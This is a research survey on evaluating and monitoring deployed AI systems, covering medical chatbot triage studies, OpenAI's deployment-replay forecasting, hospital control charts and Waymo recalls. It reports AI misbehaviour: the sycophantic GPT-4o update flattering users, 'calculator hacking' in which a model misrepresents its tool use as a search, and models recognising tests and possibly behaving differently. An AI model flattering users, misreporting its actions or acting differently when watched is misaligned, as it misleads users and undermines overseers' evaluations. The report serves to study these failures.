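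Short written cases, called vignettes, are closer to what patients ask, but a test can contain far fewer distinct vignettes than the total it reports. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They used 60 vignettes from 21 areas of medicine, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender, for a total of 960. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies.

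Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that that figure comes from only four vignettes. Two were about asthma attacks and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The 64 responses are closer to four independent trials than to 64, and they provide no evidence about how the product handles strokes or heart attacks. The product got the reference version of one of the four vignettes wrong.

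In the original test, the model also had to answer with a letter from A to D and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same vignettes to six other models. On the four emergencies, the models recommended too little urgency in 17 percent of responses in the original format. When they rewrote the vignettes as ordinary patient messages and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50 percent. It was 21 percent when the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter.

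All of the free-text errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the graders classed as care within 24 to 48 hours. This is partly a scoring problem, although later the same day may be too late for someone with ketoacidosis. In 60 percent of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient first had to check or report, and a single-message test ends before the patient can reply.

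Results also go out of date quickly. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found 11,628 papers and other records on medical language models from January 2023 to June 2026, of which 2.5 percent had a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Among the 58 randomised trials that named a model, the median trial tested one released 21 months earlier. Sixty-two percent of these trials tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, which suggests that slow research is not the main reason for the delay. Half of the trials did not identify the version, so it is unclear exactly which system their results apply to.

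### The Oxford symptom study

A model's good test scores may not mean that people do well when they use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study led from the University of Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

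The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine they were the patient. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 percent. People without a language model chose the right course of action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using one.

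The researchers also checked how often the models mentioned a relevant condition while talking to participants.

| Model names a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

On average, accuracy fell about 26 percentage points by the time the model suggested conditions, and at least 34 more between those suggestions and the participant's final answer. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants did little to filter out the wrong ones, as only 38.7 percent of the conditions they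 listed were correct.

A test without users can't detect either loss, because it gives the model the whole scenario and ends with the model's answer. It might not even rank the models correctly. Command R+ did worst on the full scenarios and best in conversation, though its lead was within the margin of error. Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while its users scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario.

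Another language model playing the patient was a poor substitute for the human participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

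The participants were not ill, and they used models from 2024. Newer models may be better at drawing out symptoms, but there is little evidence either way. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested three models on four cases that began with a vague or misleading complaint. In 9 of the 12 model-case combinations, the model recommended self-care or home management before the patient had answered a single question. Adding an instruction on how to start a consultation stopped this, but the models still did not reliably ask for the decisive facts. Few studies test what users do. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies on symptoms and self-care, whose evidence was mostly people's own reports of how they used and viewed chatbots.

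### Red-teaming and the GPT-4o update

In *red-teaming*, people or other models deliberately search for requests that make a model misbehave. It suits rare and severe failures, because a tester can try many ways to get instructions for a weapon without waiting for a user to ask. But it doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often users would make the same requests. Testers also look mostly for harms they already have in mind. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety tests that could block a release at the time dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company used red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products.

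The failure that OpenAI missed came up in ordinary conversations. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

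The update had gone through a form of staged access. OpenAI first tested the model offline on skills such as maths and coding, and on its personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and released the update.

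A larger trial would probably have produced the same result. The company judged its A/B tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had also trained the model on such ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its advice is good. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar fault, because its developers scored it against a poor definition of sepsis.

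After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes offer a new model first to volunteers who want to give feedback. The changes to hands-on testing matter more for unexpected failures than the sycophancy tests do, because an expert who talks to a model can notice something that nobody thought to measure. These changes will only work if managers are willing to hold back a release because of a tester's impression.

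### Replaying real conversations

Once a product is in use, its developers can build tests from what people ask it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about its use of tools. The researchers use the share of replies showing each kind to forecast how often it will occur after release.

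This resembles a silent trial on stored messages. The sample is representative of recent use without anyone having to define the operating domain.

The researchers tested the method on models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the actual rates, but made those for earlier models in hindsight. They compared the forecasts with those from an older OpenAI test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time. The older test was right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Across all 20 kinds, the replays were right 84 percent of the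 time.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and that forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Repeating the last model's rates would probably correlate well too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the replays were not significantly more accurate overall than assuming that rates had not changed ($p = 0.66$). They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is when developers most need a warning.

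The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between their test set-up and the live product. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two had matched perfectly.

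The only evidence on whether replays can reveal failures nobody has listed also comes from calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. An automated search of the replays would have found it before release, but the researchers ran that search afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Replays are also harder for language models to recognise as tests than most other tests are. This matters because models can often recognise a test and may behave differently in one. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of replays as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and nearly 100 percent of traditional tests.

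OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If 500 million people each sent one message a week, behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages would still happen 2,500 times a week. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it, as in importance sampling, but developers would need some idea of which conversations are risky. OpenAI still considers red-teaming necessary because the method can miss rare failures.

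The replays also depend on what people asked an older model, and they may ask a more capable one for different things. The sample left out business accounts, other companies' software that runs on OpenAI's models, and every conversation with an attached file, so it included no photographs of rashes. Each replay ends after one reply, and a grader who sees only the conversation can't tell whether the user left out a symptom or whether they followed the advice. Replays would therefore have missed much of what went wrong in the Oxford study.

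Replaying is harder when a model can take actions such as editing files, because an unreleased model could damage a live system. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They showed a third model pairs of real and imitated sessions and asked which was real. It mistook the imitation for the real session only 11.6 percent of the time at first, but 49.5 percent once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of past responses.

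Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay those in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. In 63.9 percent of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave less.

### Does broad training help with rare cases?

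A language model has probably encountered most rare diseases many times in its training text, because doctors write about them far more than their frequency would suggest. A pedestrian detector, by contrast, learns about foggy nights only if its training data includes images of them. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, is evidence that a language model's exposure to rare diseases helps with diagnosis. Students with a language model gave the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. For granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3 percent with a model and zero without. The trial used only a few cases, and medical students are probably better than the Oxford participants at describing a case and judging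 the suggestions.

The ChatGPT Health results suggest the opposite. The system erred most often at the extremes, in 35 percent of non-urgent cases and 48 percent of emergencies. In the study's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer said the distribution of the training data probably caused this. That would fit the curse of rarity if emergencies make up a small part of what people write about their symptoms, but only OpenAI could check. The scoring may also have contributed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that 24 of the 60 vignettes had two acceptable answers, while the four clear emergencies each had one.

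Broad training probably leaves fewer subjects entirely uncovered, but it makes the remaining gaps harder to find. Team B could find its gaps by looking for empty cells in a table of light and weather. For a language model, a gap may be a particular way of describing a familiar problem, and nobody can list all of those. In the Oxford study, two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A tester who had tried only the wording that got the correct advice would have recorded a pass.

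## What does monitoring after release catch, and do the repairs work?

After release, people use the system with wordings, on roads and for patients that no tester tried. Developers learn from these cases only if someone records what the system did, finds out what it should have done, and notices when the two differ too often.

### Records and outcomes

For each case, a hospital can store the input, the output, the model's confidence, the software version, and whether staff followed the advice. The version matters because a jump in errors just after an update suggests that the update caused it. Cars produce too much sensor data to keep it all, so engineers save the moments around a trigger such as hard braking, a collision or a request for remote help. If a car makes a mistake while driving smoothly, it may set off none of these triggers, and the data may not be saved.

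The correct answer is usually known only after the model makes its prediction. The delay is seconds for a car cutting in, hours or days for sepsis, and sometimes years for a child's kidney. If outcomes take 90 days, a model that reads 500 scans a day and starts to fail today will read 45,000 scans before the first of their outcomes is known.

A hospital can find errors sooner by asking experts to re-read a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answers. This also catches errors among patients whom the model cleared and nobody examined again. But experts are expensive, and if the model is wrong 5 percent of the time, a sample of 50 scans a week contains only two or three errors on average.

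### Control charts

Once outcomes arrive, someone has to decide whether a rise in errors is due to chance. Factories have long used *control charts* for this. Suppose a model is normally wrong on 5 percent of its 500 daily cases, or 25 a day. Chance alone gives the daily count a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}$, or about 4.9. A common rule raises an alarm when the count is three standard deviations above normal, which is 40 or more errors in this example. Chance alone would trigger that alarm about once a year.

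If the error rate doubles to 10 percent, this chart will almost certainly raise the alarm within a day or two. If the rate creeps up to 6 percent, the alarm takes more than three weeks on average, because 30 errors a day is well within the normal range. A *cumulative sum* chart is better at detecting small changes, because it adds up each day's excess. If $x_t$ is the number of errors on day $t$, the running total is

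$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 27.5)$$

The 27.5 is halfway between the normal 25 errors and the 30 that the hospital wants to detect. With the alarm set at a total of 20, false alarms are about as rare as before, but the chart detects the rise to 6 percent in about eight days. Any delay in the outcomes adds to that time.

Inputs arrive without delay, so hospitals can also use them every day to repeat the drift tests described earlier. But a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate, run daily, gives about 18 false alarms a year, and running it on 20 factors gives about one a day. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but make real changes harder to detect. Many real changes are harmless, so a drift alarm is a good reason to review some cases but not enough reason by itself to switch the model off.

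### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Developers can also estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model gives case $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being positive and answers yes or no accordingly, its expected accuracy over $n$ cases is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(p_i,\, 1-p_i)$$

Suppose the model is 95 percent confident about 400 scans and 70 percent confident about 100. Its estimated accuracy is its average confidence, 90 percent. If the next day's scans split 300 to 200, the estimate falls to 85 percent, and this drop can be calculated without waiting for diagnoses.

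The estimate holds only if the model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. A distribution shift can make the model's confidence stop matching its accuracy, and then the estimate fails just when the hospital needs it. The surgical-instrument model became more confident on frames from robotic surgery on pigs, which would have raised its estimated accuracy. The method also can't detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

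### One rare condition at 500 cases a day

Now suppose one scan in 10,000 shows a particular dangerous condition. At 500 scans a day, the hospital sees a case every 20 days on average. If the model misses 20 percent of them, the hospital can expect one miss every 100 days. The chance of no miss is 37 percent in the first 100 days and 5 percent in the first 300.

During those first 100 days, the model makes about 2,500 other errors, so no chart of the overall error rate will show the problem. A separate chart for the condition covers only about 18 cases a year. If it raises an alarm at eight misses in a year, the chance of a false alarm is just under 2 percent. But if an update doubles the miss rate to 40 percent, the chance of an alarm within a year is only 44 percent.

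Fifty such hospitals together would see about 75 cases a month. If they all used the same version of the model and the same definition of a miss, a rise from 15 misses a month to 30 would be obvious almost immediately. The four health systems in the sepsis study each needed a different threshold, which suggests how hard pooling data can be.

### When a good alert looks like a false one

Treatment prompted by an alert can make a correct prediction look wrong, as with the sepsis model, and the effect can be large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless doctors treat them early, and a model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. In a silent trial nobody acts on the flags, but in live use doctors treat all 150 and prevent 60 of the 80 from deteriorating.

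| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 150 | 20 of 150 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 850 | 20 of 850 |
| Share of alerts that look correct | 53% | 13% |
| Share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged | 80% | 50% |

Both columns describe the same model, and in the second its use has spared 60 people. Yet a control chart would show its measured performance collapsing, and the drop would look worse the more effective the treatment was. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the model would learn that the warning signs are fairly harmless.

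The hospital could hide a random share of alerts to keep a fair comparison, but few doctors would accept that for sepsis. Until every ward has the system, the hospital can instead compare wards with and without it, as described earlier.

### Reports, thresholds and hospital practice

Staff can report problems that nobody thought to track, as Michigan's nurses did when there were too many sepsis alerts. Reports undercount errors, though, because people have to recognise an error and take the time to write it up.

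A monitoring signal is of little use unless someone has decided beforehand how to respond to it. A hospital might have an engineer investigate every drift alarm, return the model to silent mode if its error rate stays above a limit for a week, and suspend it immediately after a serious injury. Developers can also *roll back* to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this only fixes faults that the update introduced.

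There is little published evidence on how often hospitals monitor or repair models after release. El Arab and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2026 and found few studies of live use, mostly from wealthy countries and disproportionately in radiology. Some hospitals looked at workload, fairness and user feedback as well as accuracy, and monitoring was more useful where a hospital had a set procedure for correcting the problems it found. The review did not systematically search preprints, regulators' databases or suppliers' documents, and hospitals may well keep unpublished records. Still, many hospitals kept using Epic's first sepsis model for years after the Michigan study, so even strong published evidence against a model can be slow to change practice.

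Driverless cars are a much better documented case. Waymo owns its whole fleet and controls the software on every car, so it has the pooled data that separate hospitals lack. US law also requires it to file public reports on its recalls.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report as the basis and no reports from the manufacturer. NHTSA thought it very likely that similar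 incidents had already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo, but the district found 19 violations. Five of them came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that software updates would resolve the issue, according to the district's letter to NHTSA, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In one case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

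Phil Koopman, the safety engineer quoted earlier, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on somebody seeing the car. The number of violations recorded in a city therefore depends a lot on how closely the city monitors for them.

Waymo's own monitoring had also detected the fault. The company gave its account in a December recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

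| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases a new version of its driverless software |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs the version across much of the fleet |
| 22 September | Field monitoring records the first event later traced to the fault |
| October | Engineers analyse a rise in cars passing stopped buses, and find the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent update |
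| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the update on all affected cars in steps |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |

The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After a car stopped for a school bus, the software could now classify the car as blocking the bus and move it on to clear the road. The later update made the software prioritize staying stopped for a bus with its signals on over getting out of its way.

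Waymo repaired its fleet 56 days after the first known event. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. No car hit anyone. Monitoring found a fault that testing before release had missed, but only after many cars had repeated the mistake. The 100 million miles that Waymo had driven by July 2025 did not reveal the fault because the cars did not have it until August.

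The filing may not explain every violation. It attributes 12 citations to the fault, but Austin had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta six, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Police don't issue a citation for every violation, so the other violations could have had the same cause. But Atlanta's count began in May, and any violation before the August release must have had a different cause.

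### Violations after the repair

Some of the cars involved in the five Austin violations after Waymo's assurance may still have had the old software, because the company only began to install the update on 5 November. This makes the violations weaker evidence against the repair, but they still show that the assurance came too early.

Later violations are harder to excuse. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the Austin total had reached 24 by mid-January, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* counts at least four since the November update. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Waymo refused, saying the update was sufficient and its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios'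 *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Checking this would require the number of violations per stopped bus for both. Waymo says only that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", while its safety chief says human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 violations a year before the district reduced them. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, how the company had learned of each incident, and what could lead it to take its fleet off the road.

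The best-documented violation after the repair involved a human mistake. On 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that it was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, but the worker answered "No" and the car drove past.

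Four other vehicles passed the same bus before the worker replied, and a fifth passed it after waiting behind the Waymo. Evidently, human drivers and remote workers make this mistake too. The November update addressed cars incorrectly detecting that they were blocking a bus, and it could hardly have prevented a worker's wrong answer. It is unclear why the car needed the worker's help. NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and it is also investigating a violation that occurred two days later.

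On 23 January a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo also said that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The model covers only what happens once the child appears, so a driver who had already slowed down because of the children and double-parked cars might have done better than both the Waymo car and the modelled driver. NHTSA opened a separate investigation, which covers whether the car should have been driving differently near a school at drop-off time.

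### What "most incidents" can show

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the school-bus repair had worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

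The repair clearly did not end the violations, but it could still have reduced them greatly, even though most of the counted incidents came after it. Waymo's cars had the faulty release for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and roughly 36 weeks of school followed before the inquiry. At an unchanged weekly rate, about 80 percent of the incidents would have come after the repair. If the incidents were split evenly, the weekly rate would have fallen by three quarters, and the rate per mile by more, since the fleet was driving nearly twice as far each week by the spring. This is only an illustration, because some incidents may predate the release and the regulator may have stopped counting well before November. The total count is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

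Waymo's figure of seven months without a citation since March includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires a camera or a police officer to catch the violation. The figure still suggests that the cars improved in places like Austin, where buses have cameras, but it is much weaker evidence about cities where buses don't have them.

### Floods, roadworks and hand signals

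Waymo issued four more recalls in 2026. On 20 April an empty car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with software going back to March 2022, so the weakness was probably years old. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It was still working on a permanent repair when it filed the report in May.

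Freeway roadworks proved harder to handle. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' detection of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the update made the software better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

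That repair failed too. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo limited where its cars could drive on 6 November, to keep them away from closed lanes, but three more drove into a construction zone marked with cones on 9 November. On 10 November, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

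California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and on 19 November filed a recall of all 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. At the end of November it still had no permanent repair.

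Waymo filed its other November recall for the same 4,488 vehicles, after a crash in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The car recognised the officer's signal and stopped. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and when the way ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain a signal once the person giving it was out of sight. It finished updating the fleet on 6 November, about six months after the crash.

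Waymo first responded to floods and closed lanes by shrinking the operating domain. This is a quick repair, and a sound one if the company can predict where the danger will be. A weather forecast gives some warning of a flooded road, but construction crews and police can close a lane in minutes. The cars that entered a closed lane on 9 November were operating under limits meant to keep them out.

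Waymo also restricted driving at very different points. It did so on the day of a single flood, but kept its cars running during school hours through two dozen violations in Austin. It chose to restrict freeway driving in April, May and November, but in November it stopped freeway driving completely only after California's ban. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to stand down when its software keeps breaking a rule of the road, and whether people outside the company should have a say. Waymo may have such criteria, but they are hard to infer from these decisions.

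### Was missing training data the cause?

Waymo's filings on school buses, floods and the spring construction zones don't list missing training data as a cause, and neither does NTSB's preliminary report. The causes Waymo gives mostly concern how a car handled something it had already detected. It stopped for the bus, then gave too much weight to not blocking it. It detected the flood but only slowed. It recognised the officer's signal but later lost it, much as the Uber car in Tempe lost track of where a woman had been walking.

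The closed lanes are the most plausible exception. In its summer filing, Waymo said the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Too few examples of unusual cone layouts could explain a failure to recognise the zone, but so could problems with the sensors, the maps, or the way the software combines them.

*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the Austin school district in December 2025, after a repair, to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Waymo presumably wanted more of this data, but it may have wanted it for testing the software, and wanting more examples does not show that a lack of them caused the violations. Koopman suspects that end-to-end training is part of the problem, but he does not claim to know the cause.

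The evidence for a gap in testing is stronger. Waymo's cars encounter thousands of school buses a week, and the August release behaved worse around them than the previous version. Waymo's tests either left out the case where the software classifies the car as blocking a stopped bus, or included it and failed to detect the mistake. More training images of school buses would not have fixed either problem.

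## What do regulators and standards require?

No US federal rule required Waymo to show anyone its test results before it installed the August 2025 release. Aircraft makers, by contrast, need a regulator's approval before they can install a safety-related machine-learning system, and companies that sell software for reading medical scans usually need clearance. Most of the rules require data that match the conditions of use, but hardly any specify how close the match must be.

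In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons. The European Union has a 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles and the AI Act, a general law whose strictest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk. Carmakers can also follow two voluntary standards, ISO 21448 and UL 4600.

| Rules | Data coverage | Any number? | Testing before release | Duties afterwards |
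|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance (aviation) | Complete and representative data, with results for all pairs of parameters | All pairs, but no minimum amount of data for each | Separate test data, including unfamiliar inputs | Performance indicators and monitoring, under proposed rules |
| FDA, 510(k) route | Representative patients, under draft guidance | None in general | Comparison with a device already on sale | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |
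| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | "Sufficiently representative" data, as complete as possible | Developer sets thresholds | Tests against those thresholds | Monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents |
| ISO 21448 and UL 4600 | Evidence about known and unknown hazards | Developer sets targets | Analysis, simulation and driving tests | Monitoring in use |
| US federal rules for driverless cars | None | None | None for driving software | Crash and defect reports |
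| EU driverless vehicle regulation | Scenarios from the operating domain | One death per ten million hours, as a suggestion | Audit, track tests and road tests | Reports of safety problems |
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures | None | Tests and senior review | New tests after changes |

### Aviation

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has the most detailed requirements for data. Under objective DM-07 of its 2024 concept paper, developers should verify their data throughout a project. EASA expects them to judge completeness case by case, using several methods and a lot of expert work, because reliable information about how often conditions occur is hard to get. They should also decide how they will choose statistical tests before running any. Otherwise they could try several and report only the one their data passed.

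Objective DM-08 adds a final check, which developers can complete only after the model has passed its tests on the hardware that will run it. They reconsider whether they described the operating domain correctly and confirm that the test data cover all of it. If the developers change the model to fix a weakness the tests exposed, they may need a new test set, because they used the old one to improve the model.

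Under LM-16, developers must evaluate the model on all pairs of operating parameters. In the earlier pedestrian example, which has five factors with three values each, they would have to cover 90 pairs of values. One of these is night with fog, so the testing would expose the gap in Team A's images, but not a fault that appears only when night, fog and a child occur together.

LM-16 also lets developers choose how finely to divide each factor, and using two values instead of three reduces the number of pairs from 90 to 40. The objective sets no minimum number of images per pair, and a correct result on a single image is almost no evidence about the error rate. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below 1 percent for one pair takes about 300 images without an error. Each image contains ten pairs, so a perfectly balanced set of 2,700 images could supply 300 for each of the 90 pairs.

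Another objective, LM-04, asks for a mathematical limit on how much worse the model could do on new data than on its training data. One formula that EASA gives is

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and $d$ measures how flexible the type of model is. If $d$ is one million and a developer has ten million examples, the formula allows a gap of 55 percentage points. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that these limits are often too loose for large neural networks, and suggests calculating a limit from a large test set instead. Both calculations assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, so neither can make up for unrepresentative data.

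In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which are not yet binding law. According to the agency's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, companies would have to ensure their training, validation and test data represent the conditions of use. They would also have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations once the system is in service.

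A second proposal will connect these specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), a conference paper from September, does not list it among recent work. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and aircraft systems that work with little or no human involvement.

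### Medical devices in the US

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, the predicate. FDA can ask for clinical data, but the route does not require a prospective study, in which researchers try the device on new patients and follow what happens. Many manufacturers can use stored scans instead. Such evidence can miss a complete failure, as it did with the Toronto kidney model.

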